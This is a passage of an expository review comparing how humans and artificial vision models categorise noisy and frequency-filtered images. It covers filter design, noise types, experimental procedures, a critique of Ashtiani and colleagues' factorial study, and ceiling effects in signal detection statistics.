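# Comparing human and machine image categorisation with noisy and frequency-filtered pictures

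## How images are filtered, degraded and shown to people and models

Image categorisation means assigning a picture to a class, such as dog or truck. People do it in a fraction of a second. Artificial neural networks, which learn the task from large sets of labelled photographs, have matched them on clear pictures for about a decade. Clear pictures therefore reveal little about whether people and networks work in the same way, so vision scientists make the task harder by adding noise to a photograph or removing its coarse or fine detail, and measure how accuracy falls.

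The question behind these experiments is whether a person and a model that find the same degraded pictures hard also see alike. They may not, because heavy blur can remove whatever distinguishes a duck from a pigeon, and any observer will then confuse the two, however it works internally. Thompson (2021), in *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, adds that a single accuracy value captures human vision poorly. Some filtering choices alone can also reverse a result.

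### Pictures as sums of waves

A greyscale photograph is a grid of brightness values. The Fourier transform rewrites that grid as a sum of gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark stripes at various orientations. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of cycles (one light and one dark stripe) per image. Its amplitude is the strength of the stripes, and its phase is their position. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the range from 28 to 56 cycles per image is one octave wide. One cycle needs at least two pixels, so a picture 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for the networks discussed here, can carry at most 112 cycles per image.

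Photographs of natural scenes have rather similar amplitudes, which fall roughly as 1/f, halving each time the frequency f doubles. Scenes differ mostly in phase, a point that *Different symmetries, different mechanisms* credits to earlier work by Oppenheim and Lim and by Piotrowski and Campbell. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, images with natural phases and random amplitudes largely preserved the edges in the scene, while images with natural amplitudes and random phases preserved only the power spectrum, which is the squared amplitude at each frequency.

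### Filters, and what they do besides filtering

A filter multiplies the amplitude of each grating by a number between 0 and 1 and leaves its phase alone. Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, used Gaussian filters, the most common kind. Their low-pass filter, which keeps coarse structure, is

$$H_{LP}(u,v)=\exp\left(-\frac{(u/M)^2+(v/N)^2}{2F^2}\right)$$

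Here u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, M and N are the highest frequencies along those two axes, and F is the cut-off, a fraction between 0 and 1. The high-pass filter keeps what the low-pass filter discards, and the band-pass filter is the difference between two low-pass filters with cut-offs F₁ < F₂:

$$H_{HP}=1-H_{LP}, \qquad H_{BP}=H_{LP2}-H_{LP1}$$

With F₁ = 0.25 and F₂ = 0.60, these formulas split a picture into low, intermediate and high frequency bands that sum to the original.

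The low-pass filter falls off gradually, passing 61% of the amplitude at the cut-off and 14% at twice the cut-off. Papers define the cut-off differently. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) also builds its octave bands from Gaussian filters, but puts the cut-off where the response is exactly one half. Other papers specify only the standard deviation σ of a blur in pixels. For a picture N pixels wide, such a blur halves the amplitude at about 0.187 N/σ cycles per image, which is 14 cycles per image for a 3-pixel blur of a 224-pixel picture.

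The gentle slope has consequences. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, point out that Gaussian blur can leave a good deal of energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band that earlier work had linked to human object recognition. Some experiments that set out to test the low frequencies may therefore have been testing this middle band as well. A sharp filter that cuts everything beyond a fixed frequency avoids the leak, but it produces ringing, visible ripples alongside the edges. The Butterworth filter is a compromise, with response

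$$B(r)=\frac{1}{1+(r/f_c)^{2n}}$$

at frequency r, where f_c is the cut-off and a larger order n gives a steeper fall.

Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, tested how much the choice of filter matters. People sorted briefly shown scenes into six categories, such as beaches and offices. They did better on low-pass than high-pass scenes with the sharp filter, worse with the Gaussian filter, and about equally well with either of two Butterworth filters, where there was no reliable difference. Perfetto and colleagues attribute the Gaussian result to coarse structure leaking into the high-pass scenes. This seems right, because coarse structure is so strong in natural scenes that even a small leak is visible.

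Most of a photograph's contrast is in its low frequencies, so a high-pass picture is mostly a faint grey. In the first experiment by Perfetto and colleagues, people categorised 48.6% of low-pass scenes correctly but only 17.3% of high-pass ones, which is about what guessing among six categories would give. After the experimenters equalised the contrast of the two versions, the figures were 52.3% and 53.9%, so the apparent advantage of coarse information came from its higher contrast. Drawing the fine detail as dark lines on a light background, instead of light and dark lines on grey, also raised accuracy on high-pass scenes from 49.3% to 57.4%.

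Not every study equalises contrast. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) restored only the average brightness of their high-pass pictures, which faded towards uniform grey as the filter got stricter. Ashtiani and colleagues mention no contrast adjustment in their methods either, and their intermediate band loses contrast because the difference between their two Gaussians never passes more than about 57% of any frequency component. Leaving contrast alone is defensible because it preserves the natural balance of energy across frequencies, but a drop in accuracy may then come from faintness as much as from missing detail.

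### From cycles per image to cycles per degree

Cycles per image measure spatial frequency relative to the size of the picture, but the eye's sensitivity depends on the size of the stripes on the retina, so vision scientists also use cycles per degree of visual angle. An image of width s at viewing distance d spans an angle of 2 arctan(s/(2d)), and dividing cycles per image by that angle in degrees gives cycles per degree.

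Geirhos and colleagues used a monitor on which 1,920 pixels spanned 484 mm, so a picture 256 pixels wide measured 64.5 mm. From 123 cm away it covered 3°, so a cut-off of 28 cycles per image would be 28/3, or 9.3, cycles per degree. Halving the viewing distance or doubling the picture's width on the screen would reduce this to 4.7 cycles per degree.

| Display | Image width | 28 cycles per image equals |
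|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, from 123 cm | 3° | 9.3 cycles per degree |
| Same picture from 61.5 cm | 6° | 4.7 cycles per degree |
| Ashtiani and colleagues, from 60 cm | 11° | 2.5 cycles per degree |
| Perfetto and colleagues, from 57 cm | about 39° | 0.7 cycles per degree |

Human contrast sensitivity, the ability to detect faint gratings, peaks at around 4–6 cycles per degree according to the reference curve in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). The same cut-off therefore lies above the peak on the first display and well below it on the last. The peak moves to lower frequencies when the exposure is short. A network has no viewing distance, and its spatial frequencies can be defined only in cycles per image, so a filter is equivalent for a person and a model only when the person views a particular screen from a particular distance.

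Published conversions to cycles per degree are worth checking. Ashtiani and colleagues give their two cut-offs as about 2 and 5 cycles per degree. An image 300 pixels wide that spans 11° can carry up to 13.6 cycles per degree, so cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.60 of that limit would be 3.4 and 8.2. The paper gives the monitor's limit as about 7, roughly half the 13.6 calculated from its own image dimensions.

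### Kinds of noise

White noise changes each pixel independently and has the same average power at all frequencies. Photographs have less power at high frequencies, so as the noise increases, it hides fine detail before coarse shapes. Geirhos and colleagues drew each pixel's change from a uniform distribution between −w and +w. They also trained and tested networks with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

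Spatially correlated noise has neighbouring pixels that vary together. In the version that matters here its amplitude falls as 1/f, like that of a photograph, and it looks like cloud. It covers coarse and fine structure in about equal proportion. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, made it by averaging the amplitudes of 800 object pictures and giving the result random phases. They then mixed picture S and noise N into a target image T:

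$$T=w\,S+(1-w)\,N$$

The weight w runs from 0 (noise only) to 1 (picture only). Lowering w both weakens the object and strengthens the noise. Jang and colleagues did not match the power of their white and correlated noise, so a given w does not represent an equal disturbance in both. Their design can still show whether people and networks rank the two kinds of noise differently.

Narrowband noise is confined to a chosen range of frequencies. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used seven octave-wide bands, with centre frequencies doubling from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. They used four noise strengths per band and one noise-free condition, for a total of 29 conditions.

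Phase noise shifts the picture's own gratings, whereas all of these other methods add something on top of the picture. The gratings keep their energy, so edges break up but the overall mix of coarse and fine detail stays the same. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, shifted each phase by a random amount between −w and +w degrees. On average, a fraction sin(w)/w of each component (w in radians) stays in place, which is 83% for ±60°, 41% for ±120° and nothing for ±180°. The damage is therefore not proportional to w, and mild settings do little. In a conference abstract, Braun, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2002) reported that people choosing which of two scenes contained an animal were still 75% correct at ±120°, and that accuracy closely followed the correlation between the original and the distorted picture. Phase noise also lowers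 local contrast, but Wichmann and colleagues found that people did better when only contrast was reduced, so the broken edges also impair performance.

The "phase-scrambled noise" of Jang and colleagues is a separate cloud pattern laid over an intact picture, so it belongs with correlated noise despite its name. Ashtiani and colleagues give their phase noise as a percentage, from 20 to 50%, and use a different method to produce it, so their 50% can't be assumed to equal ±90°.

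Strong additive noise can also push pixel values outside the range from black to white that a display can show. Software clips these values, so the noise no longer has the intended distribution. Geirhos and colleagues first cut the contrast of their pictures to 30%, which prevented clipping up to w = 0.35. Clipping affected 17.2% of pixels at w = 0.6 and 44.4% at w = 0.9. Subramanian and colleagues cut contrast to 20% for the same reason. As a result, even the pictures in the "no noise" condition of these experiments look washed out.

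### Removing a band or masking it

To find out which frequencies matter for recognition, an experimenter can filter out a band or mask it by adding narrowband noise to the intact picture. Filtering tests whether the remaining frequencies are enough. Photographs are highly redundant, so people may do well without a band they normally use. Masking tests whether noise in the band impairs recognition. Subramanian and colleagues interpret a large drop in performance under masking as a sign that the observer relies on that band. This is the standard interpretation in human psychophysics, but a network might also do worse because it cannot exclude noise at frequencies it hardly needs.

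Filtering and masking give different results in people, as Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work on letters. A filtering study and a masking study may therefore both be right even if they disagree about which frequencies humans use.

The degree to which noise impairs performance depends on the observer as well as on the noise. Conrey and Gold (2009) compared people with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information in the stimulus. People came closest to the ideal observer's performance in low-pass noise, followed by white noise and then high-pass noise.

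### A trial for a person

Many later comparisons rely on a procedure established by Geirhos and colleagues. The participant sits in a dark room with their head on a chin rest. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 ms, then the picture appears for 200 ms. A 1/f noise pattern replaces it for another 200 ms as a backward mask, which limits further visual processing of the picture. Sixteen category icons then appear for 1,500 ms, and the participant clicks one, guessing if unsure. Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds, and nobody sees the same picture twice within an experiment. Missed responses, 1.91% of trials on average, count as errors.

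The short exposure and the mask are meant to make human vision more comparable to standard networks, which pass information only from input to output. The brain also sends signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Masking reduces the influence of this feedback but probably does not eliminate it.

Other studies depart from this pattern. Ashtiani and colleagues showed each picture for 12.5 ms (one monitor frame), followed by a 12.5 ms blank and a 150 ms mask, and participants pressed one of two keys as quickly and accurately as they could. Subramanian and colleagues recruited 14 people online and gave them unlimited time to answer. Human accuracy on a degraded picture therefore has to be read relative to the exposure used. The human data are also older than many of the models. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still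 takes its human responses from the roughly 83,000 trials that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018.

How hard a picture is to categorise also depends on how specific the label must be. Labels can be superordinate (animal), basic (bird) or subordinate (duck). Ashtiani and colleagues crossed these levels with frequency band and noise, asking people to separate animals from cars, birds from other animals, or ducks from pigeons. The 16 categories used by Geirhos and colleagues, including dog, chair and truck, are basic-level names, which people give most readily. Jang and colleagues used some finer categories, with schooner and speedboat as separate answers.

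Raw percentages from two-choice and sixteen-choice tasks are not directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% correct with two options and 6.25% with sixteen. A score of 75% in a two-choice task is halfway between chance and perfect, and the equivalent score with sixteen choices is about 53%.

### A trial for a model

Before a network processes a picture, software usually scales it to 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 × 224, copies a greyscale image into the red, green and blue channels, and shifts the pixel values to match the statistics of the training photographs. When Subramanian and colleagues skipped that last step, only 20 of their 76 networks got more than half of the noise-free pictures right.

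The images shown to people and networks sometimes differ slightly. In the first half of their experiments, Geirhos and colleagues showed people the full 256-pixel picture but gave the networks only its centre; later they gave both the same 224-pixel version. Resizing also matters because shrinking an image discards its high frequencies, as Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. A model that shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels keeps nothing above 32 cycles per image, so the resizing acts as a low-pass filter before the model does any other processing.

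The network then produces a score for each class it was trained on. For most networks here, those classes are the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and include over a hundred breeds of dog. Researchers have to map these fine labels to the coarse categories that people choose from. Geirhos and colleagues discarded labels outside their 16 categories, added up the probabilities within each category, and took the largest total as the network's answer. Subramanian and colleagues averaged the probabilities within each category instead of adding them up.

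Adding the probabilities of a category's fine labels can give a different answer from averaging them. Suppose one category has 100 fine labels and another has only one. If heavy noise leaves a network with equal probability on every label, adding favours the large category a hundred to one, while averaging gives a tie. A model's apparent bias towards "dog", a category with many fine labels, can therefore come partly from the scoring. But if the network puts 90% on one of the 100 labels and 2% on the single label, averaging scores the large category at 0.9% and the small one at 2%, and wrongly picks the small one.

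The following kinds of model appear in the comparisons:

- HMAX-type models pass a picture through fixed filters for oriented edges, keep the strongest responses, and hand the result to a simple classifier.
- Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet, learn their own filters from labelled photographs.
- Noise-trained and blur-trained networks, like those in Jang and colleagues and in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, are convolutional networks with degraded pictures in their training.
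- Adversarially trained networks learn from pictures with small alterations that an algorithm has computed to mislead them.
- Brain-aligned networks, the subject of Shao and colleagues, learn to categorise and to match recorded activity from the human visual cortex at the same time.
- Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another.
- CLIP-type models learn to match pictures with captions, so Wolff and colleagues could test one by comparing each picture with the 16 category names, without further training.
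- Generative classifiers use an image generator, and choose the label under which it best accounts for the picture.
- Multimodal language models take a picture together with a written question and answer in words, which makes the wording of the question part of the test.

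## A factorial test: category level, frequency band and noise

Many experiments degrade pictures in one way at a time. Ashtiani and colleagues used a factorial design, which combines every setting of one factor with every setting of the others, and tested both people and two models on the full set of combinations. This design can reveal interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, blur might make it much harder to tell ducks from pigeons without affecting the ability to tell ducks from cars. An experiment with only one of those tasks could not detect that interaction.

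The main aim was to find out whether people register "animal" before "bird", and "bird" before "duck". The models were included to help explain the result. If simple programs also did poorly in the conditions that people found hard, the cause might be the information in each frequency band, and there would be less need to look for an explanation in the brain.

### Sixty conditions

Ashtiani and colleagues collected 200 side-view photographs of each of five classes (ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars), mostly from ImageNet, and turned them into greyscale squares of 300 × 300 pixels. Each task was a choice between two classes:

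- Superordinate: one kind of animal against cars, in four versions (duck, pigeon, cat or dog).
- Basic: a bird against another animal, in four versions (duck or pigeon against cat or dog).
- Subordinate: ducks against pigeons.

The pictures were either unfiltered or filtered to the low, intermediate or high frequency band, with 0, 20, 30, 40 or 50% phase noise. Three category levels, four filter settings and five noise settings make 60 conditions. Each session had 240 test trials, all from one task and one of four image sets, so the more varied sets had fewer trials per condition.

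| Set of images | Trials per condition for each observer |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no noise | 240 |
| Filtered, no noise | 80 per band |
| Unfiltered, noisy | 60 per noise level |
| Filtered and noisy | 20 per combination of band and noise level |

For each set, 40 people did the superordinate tasks and 40 did the basic ones, with ten people on each version, and another 20 did the subordinate task. Each trial showed a fixation point for 500 ms, then the picture for 12.5 ms, then the mask. Before the test, people practised on 20 other pictures and learned after each one whether they had been right.

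Twenty trials per condition give only a rough measure of one person's accuracy. The score can change only in steps of 5 percentage points, and if the person's true accuracy is 80%, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 9 points. The group averages are much more precise.

In the superordinate task, someone who sees only ducks and cars can choose between "duck" and "car" on every trial without considering animals in general. The levels therefore differ mainly in how much the two classes look alike. Ashtiani and colleagues attribute the superordinate results partly to the huge variation among the objects in each category, but that explanation applies to animals as a whole, not to a session in which every animal was a duck. Loschky and Larson (2010) provide some support for Ashtiani and colleagues' labels. They used scenes, masked within 72 ms of appearing, and found that observers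 treated a choice between two basic-level categories like a superordinate one when it crossed the boundary between natural and man-made, as a choice between ducks and cars does.

### What people got right, and how fast

Ashtiani and colleagues plotted their mean accuracies but did not tabulate them, so the evidence consists of the order of the conditions and the statistical tests. They used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the spread between conditions with the spread within them. The ratio of the two, F, is around 1 when a factor has no effect and grows as the effect becomes larger relative to the spread within conditions.

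Without noise, superordinate accuracy was very high in every band. It fell slightly from the low band to the high band, but not significantly. Basic-level accuracy was lowest in the low band and rose with frequency. Subordinate accuracy rose more steeply, with large losses in both the low and intermediate bands. In the high band, accuracy was nearly the same at all three levels. Which animals people had to tell apart had no detectable effect (F = 0.72 among the four superordinate tasks and 0.10 among the four basic ones).

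Ashtiani and colleagues conclude that low-frequency information is "sufficient and necessary" for superordinate categorisation. The data fit "sufficient" but not "necessary", because people who saw only the high band still did very well.

At every category level, reaction times rose from the low band to the intermediate band to the high band. People were faster at superordinate tasks than at basic ones, and faster at basic tasks than at the subordinate one, with the largest differences in the low band. Unfiltered pictures took about as long as low-band ones. At the basic and subordinate levels, the low band produced the fastest answers and the most errors. Some of that speed may come from people guessing early when pictures were too blurred to categorise.

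Noise lowered accuracy and slowed responses in every condition. The low-frequency band still gave the best superordinate accuracy at 50% noise, and the high-frequency band still gave the best accuracy at the finer levels. The F values below come from two analyses, one of the noise-free pictures and one of all five noise settings.

| Effect | Accuracy, no noise | Reaction time, no noise | Accuracy, all noise settings | Reaction time, all noise settings |
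|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | – | – | 243.8 | 156.3 |
| Category level | – | – | 99.6 | 202.1 |
| Frequency band | – | – | 74.3 | 327.7 |
| Band × level | 10.5 | 61.9 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Band × noise | – | – | 1.9 | significant |
| Noise × level | – | – | not significant | not significant |

The central result is the interaction between frequency band and category level, which is significant in all four analyses (p = 0.0001). People need different frequencies to make distinctions at different category levels. The interaction between frequency band and noise in the accuracy data is only just significant (p = 0.038).

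Noise and category level did not interact detectably, so the gaps between levels stayed much the same as noise increased. Ashtiani and colleagues take this as a sign that near-perfect scores on the clean pictures had not created the pattern, although failing to detect an interaction is weak evidence that there is none. They also report that noise lengthened reaction times but preserved their pattern. The order of the conditions did stay the same, but F for the band × level interaction fell from 61.9 to 4.1 when the noisy conditions were included, so the size of the band effect differed much less clearly between levels.

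### How low is the low band?

Picture contrast affects what these results mean, and Ashtiani and colleagues apparently left it unequal across the frequency bands. *Age-Related Differences in Spatial Frequency Processing during Scene Categorization* used scenes with a contrast of 0.21 for low-pass pictures and 0.04 for high-pass ones. When the experimenters set both to 0.1, missed responses fell from 9.7% to 1.9% and mean reaction time fell from 657 to 632 ms. The same people took part in both versions, so practice may account for some of the gain.

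Faintness could explain why Ashtiani's observers were slowest in the high band and why their superordinate accuracy tended to fall there. It can't explain the results at the finer category levels, where people did best with the faintest pictures. If anything, equal contrast would have made that advantage larger. The claim that telling ducks from pigeons takes fine detail is therefore better supported than the claim that the visual system processes fine detail later.

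Equalising contrast does not always help high-pass pictures, though. In *Spatial frequency preferences of representations of indoor and natural scene categories*, people categorised 96.5% of low-pass and 95.8% of high-pass scenes correctly at natural contrast, and 95.0% and 92.5% after equalisation. Reaction times to low-pass and high-pass scenes were within 6 ms both before and after equalisation. The scenes were easy to categorise, which left little room for any difference to appear.

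The other detail is the frequency scale, where Ashtiani and colleagues state a limit of 7 cycles per degree but the screen's geometry supports the calculated limit of 13.6. A picture that covers 11° from 60 cm away is 11.6 cm wide. It took up 300 of the 800 pixels across the screen, so the screen was about 31 cm wide, which is roughly right for the 17-inch monitor in the published paper. (The preprint, *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies* (2017), gives a 21-inch monitor, which would be far too wide.) A limit of 7 would follow if one cycle needed four pixels instead of two, so the most likely explanation is a stray factor of two.

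Because of this error, the "low" band contains higher frequencies than the stated cut-off implies. By the published formula, the two cut-offs are at 37.5 and 90 cycles per image, and the low-pass filter still passes half the amplitude at 44. The low band therefore includes a good part of the octave linked to human object recognition (28 to 56 cycles per image), and the ducks that people recognised in it were only fairly mildly blurred. Even if the stated 2 cycles per degree were correct, the lower cut-off would be at 22 cycles per image, more than twice as high as in the other object studies discussed below.

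### Which level comes first?

Ashtiani and colleagues argue that people can categorise a picture as "animal" first, then "bird", then "duck", because the visual system processes coarse structure before fine detail. Coarse structure is enough to separate animals from cars, but the finer distinctions need detail. In one version of this idea, which they take from Bar and colleagues, low-frequency information travels quickly to the front of the brain and produces a rough guess, which then guides the slower analysis of detail.

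The first step of the argument rests largely on earlier research, which has mixed results. *How does information from low and high spatial frequencies interact* overlaid the coarse structure of one scene on the fine detail of another, and found that people categorised the coarse scene faster. But *Flexible time course of spatial frequency use during scene categorization* found that the pattern differed between indoor and outdoor scenes. It randomly varied which frequencies were visible at each moment, and linked correct answers for indoor scenes to relatively high frequencies. If the order in which people use frequencies depends on the scene, it cannot show which category level comes first for all objects.

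Collin and McMullen (2005) had reached the opposite conclusion about category levels. According to Ashtiani and colleagues, that study found that people were quickest at the basic level in every frequency band. Its observers did a different task, in which they saw a category name, then a picture, and decided whether the two matched. Ashtiani and colleagues suspect that reading the name brings in language processing, which favours the everyday words of the basic level. They also point to the longer exposures in that study.

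Studies that use words keep finding a basic-level advantage. In *The Anticipatory and Task-Driven Nature of Visual Perception*, people answered basic-level questions in 556 ms with 95% accuracy, and superordinate ones in 609 ms with 87% accuracy. *Object Categorization Processing Differs According to Category Level* reports faster basic-level responses whether the word came before or after the picture. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on reading the word first, but it may still depend on having a word, since both studies used one.

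Fast tasks that ask people only to detect a target tend to favour the superordinate level. *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* (Praß, Grimsen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people responded faster and more accurately to the target "animal" than to "bird" or "dog". Ashtiani and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which eye movements at 120 ms separated superordinate categories accurately while basic-level choices were still near chance. They also cite Poncet and Fabre-Thorpe, who found the superordinate advantage at exposures from 25 to 500 ms, so the advantage does not seem to require a short exposure.

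The two groups of studies probably measure different things. Detecting an animal takes enough visual evidence to rule out the alternatives, which can be very little when the alternative is a car. Confirming that a picture fits a name also takes access to the name's meaning, and people are quickest with the names they use most. If so, we can learn a good deal about visual evidence from Ashtiani's results, but rather little about a fixed order of categories in the mind.

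Three papers summarise Collin and McMullen's results differently, but in all three summaries subordinate categorisation suffers without fine detail, as it did for the observers tested by Ashtiani and colleagues. According to Ashtiani and colleagues, Collin and McMullen found that the basic level fared best with low frequencies while the other two levels relied on higher ones. Harel and Bentin (2009), in *Stimulus Type, Level of Categorization, and Spatial-Frequencies Utilization*, write that filtering barely affected the basic or superordinate level, and that removing fine detail impaired the subordinate level. Craddock, Martinovic and Müller (2013), in *Task and Spatial Frequency Modulations of Object Processing*, write that low-pass filtering impaired both the basic and the subordinate level.

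Harel and Bentin asked 22 students to match names to faces, cars and aeroplanes. For aeroplanes, removing low or high frequencies impaired performance equally at the basic level, but removing high frequencies impaired it more when people had to tell combat jets from airliners. For faces, performance fell at both levels without low frequencies and hardly changed without high ones. Harel and Bentin conclude that the level at which recognition starts depends on both the object and the observer's goal. A design with four animals and a car can't reveal that kind of variation.

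Craddock and colleagues tested the link between the superordinate level and coarse structure more directly. Sixteen German speakers judged either whether an object was living or what grammatical gender its name had, which generally requires recognising it at the basic level. People were faster and more accurate with high-pass pictures in both tasks, and the interaction between task and band was far from significant for errors (F = 0.13) and not significant for reaction times (F = 2.2). This is the reverse of Ashtiani's superordinate result, but the pictures were not comparable:

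| Study | Low-pass cut-off (cycles per image) | High-pass cut-off (cycles per image) | Exposure | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashtiani and colleagues | 37.5 | 90 | 12.5 ms, then a mask | No equalisation described |
| Harel and Bentin | about 10 | about 65 | 300 ms | Equalised before filtering |
| Craddock and colleagues | 9.4 | 46.9 | 750 ms | Matched after filtering |

The studies define their cut-offs differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Ashtiani's low-pass filter reaches almost to the frequency where Craddock's high-pass pictures begin, and Craddock's low-pass pictures lack much of what Ashtiani counts as coarse structure. The studies also differ in exposure and contrast, and the conflicting results cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

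### Two models that compare patches

Ashtiani and colleagues gave the same tasks to two models. For each task and each kind of degradation, a model learned from 400 pictures, 200 per class, and then classified 400 new ones. Model I was of the HMAX type and worked in five steps:

1. Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation in one small part of the picture, scan the image at 16 frequencies and four orientations (the S1 layer).
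2. The model keeps the strongest local response from each pair of neighbouring frequencies, which leaves eight maps (C1).
3. It cuts random patches from the maps of the training pictures, 1,000 for each of 11 sizes from 4 × 4 to 24 × 24, and compares them with every position in a new picture (S2).
4. For each patch it records only the best match anywhere in the picture, so a picture becomes a long list of match scores (C2).
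5. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training picture with the most similar list and copies its label.

Ashtiani and colleagues restricted Model I to one band by switching off the other Gabor filters, without changing the picture. Two of the eight maps made up the high band, four the intermediate band and two the low band. The high band thus supplied 22,000 patches and, by the same count, the intermediate band supplied 44,000, so the bands differed in number of features as well as in frequency.

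Model II took 11,000 patches directly from pictures passed through the same Gaussian filters as in the human experiment. It omitted the Gabor filters and pooling but kept the best-match scores and the classifier. This tested whether the result depended on how the filtering was done.

Both models produced the same ordering as humans, though Model II was less accurate overall. Superordinate accuracy was highest in the low band and fell as frequency increased, while accuracy at the finer levels rose, so all three levels had similar accuracy in the high band. The interaction of band and level was significant in both models (F = 93.2 for Model I and 42.1 for Model II). Phase noise lowered accuracy but didn't change the ordering. Ashtiani and colleagues describe the correlation between human and model accuracies as strong but give no coefficient, so the evidence for agreement is that the curves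 have similar shapes.

They infer that the human accuracy pattern comes mainly from the information in each band. The inference is reasonable for the ordering, since patch matching of this kind is too crude to share much else with human vision. However, similar accuracies cannot show that people extract the information in the same way.

Differences in training limit the comparison most. Each model was trained on pictures with the same frequency band and noise level as its test pictures, so there was in effect a new model for each condition, whereas people had a lifetime of clear vision and 20 practice pictures. The models' scores therefore measure how well a learner can separate the classes after adapting to a particular degradation. They do not show whether a model trained only on clear photographs would cope with blur or noise, which is the harder test and the one most later comparisons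 use.

Neither model was a deep network. They learned only stored patches and labelled examples, and the HMAX design that Ashtiani and colleagues adapted dates from 2007. Deep networks were available when the study was done, and three of the four authors had already tested two of them. The results can't be applied to convolutional networks, let alone to the vision transformers and multimodal models of 2026.

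The models also had no reaction times, so they have no counterpart to the half of the human data that supports the claim about timing. Ashtiani and colleagues acknowledge the missing reaction times and suggest that a recurrent network, which processes a picture over several steps, could supply them. They add that such a network should process low frequencies first, to match the brain, and would then be expected to finish superordinate categorisation first. But building in that order would assume the first step of their argument. A better test would leave the order free and see whether the network learned to process low frequencies first.

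The resolution also differed. The models received pictures only 140 pixels high, which can carry no more than 70 cycles per image. If the pictures for Model II were filtered after resizing, the cut-offs were 17.5 and 42 cycles per image instead of the 37.5 and 90 used for people. If they were filtered before, the resizing removed most of the high band. Either way, "low" and "high" meant different frequencies for people and for Model II. The ordering still agreed, which suggests that it is fairly robust, but also that it is a rather coarse measure of agreement.

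### Deep networks and changes of viewpoint

The earlier study with deep networks, *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016), varied the object and left image quality unchanged. The researchers made pictures from three-dimensional models of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, varying position and size by up to 60%, and rotation, both within the picture plane and in depth, by up to 90°. Across ten experiments, 89 people categorised these pictures after exposures of 25 or 12.5 ms, each followed by a mask. The networks were the eight-layer AlexNet and the 19-layer VGG-19.

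Rotation in depth was the hardest change for both people and networks, followed by size, rotation in the plane and position. With natural backgrounds and the largest changes, people's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher when the objects did not rotate in depth. The accuracies of networks and people correlated significantly across conditions, although the networks were more accurate.

This removes one limit of the 2017 study but keeps another. The networks had learned their features from ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the final classifier was new for each condition and learned from 1,200 pictures with the same kind and amount of variation as the test pictures. The classifier could therefore again adapt to each condition, which may partly explain why the networks beat people who saw each picture for a fortieth of a second. As in Ashtiani's study, people and networks agreed on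 which conditions were hard on average, but this does not show whether they found the same individual pictures hard.

Nobody seems to have since run the full 60-condition design with a deep network. The closest later work is *Using texture synthesis to identify the features*, which used the layers of a deep network to generate pictures that kept simpler or more complex features of an object, and asked people for either its superordinate or its basic category. It did not test the network's own categorisation.

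Testing models would be fairly easy in a modern rerun, because a single CLIP-type model could complete all 60 conditions without retraining. The human experiment would need more care, with several animals mixed within each superordinate session, equal contrast across the bands, and cut-offs low enough to make the low band coarse.

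## Ceiling effects and the statistics of factorial comparisons

A rerun would also have to keep observers' accuracy well below 100%. When observers are nearly perfect in several conditions, the scores look alike even if some conditions are much easier than others. This is a ceiling effect, and scores close to chance cause a similar floor effect. In a factorial design, a ceiling can create an apparent interaction between two factors that act independently.

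### How a ceiling creates an interaction

Signal detection theory describes a choice between two categories, say ducks and pigeons, in terms of evidence. Suppose that each picture gives the observer one number, which tends to be higher for ducks. The numbers for each category follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are d′ apart. An unbiased observer answers "duck" whenever the number is above the midpoint between the averages. The proportion of correct answers is then

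$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi(d'/2)$$

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Now take two tasks with sensitivities of 4 and 3, and add noise that lowers both by 2.

| | d′, clean | d′, noisy | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | 4 | 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Harder task | 3 | 1 | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| Gap | 1 | 1 | 4.4 points | 15.0 points |

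The gap in accuracy more than triples even though the gap in sensitivity stays the same. With enough trials, an ANOVA on the percentages would show a significant interaction between task and noise, and a researcher might conclude that noise is more harmful to the harder task. The interaction arises because Φ flattens as d′ increases, so raising d′ from 0 to 1 adds 19 points of accuracy, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds fewer than 2.

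The gap in accuracy can even change in the opposite direction to the gap in sensitivity. If the noise halved both sensitivities, to 2 and 1.5, the accuracies would be 84.1% and 77.3%. The gap in accuracy would still grow, from 4.4 to 6.8 points, while the gap in sensitivity would shrink from 1 to 0.5.

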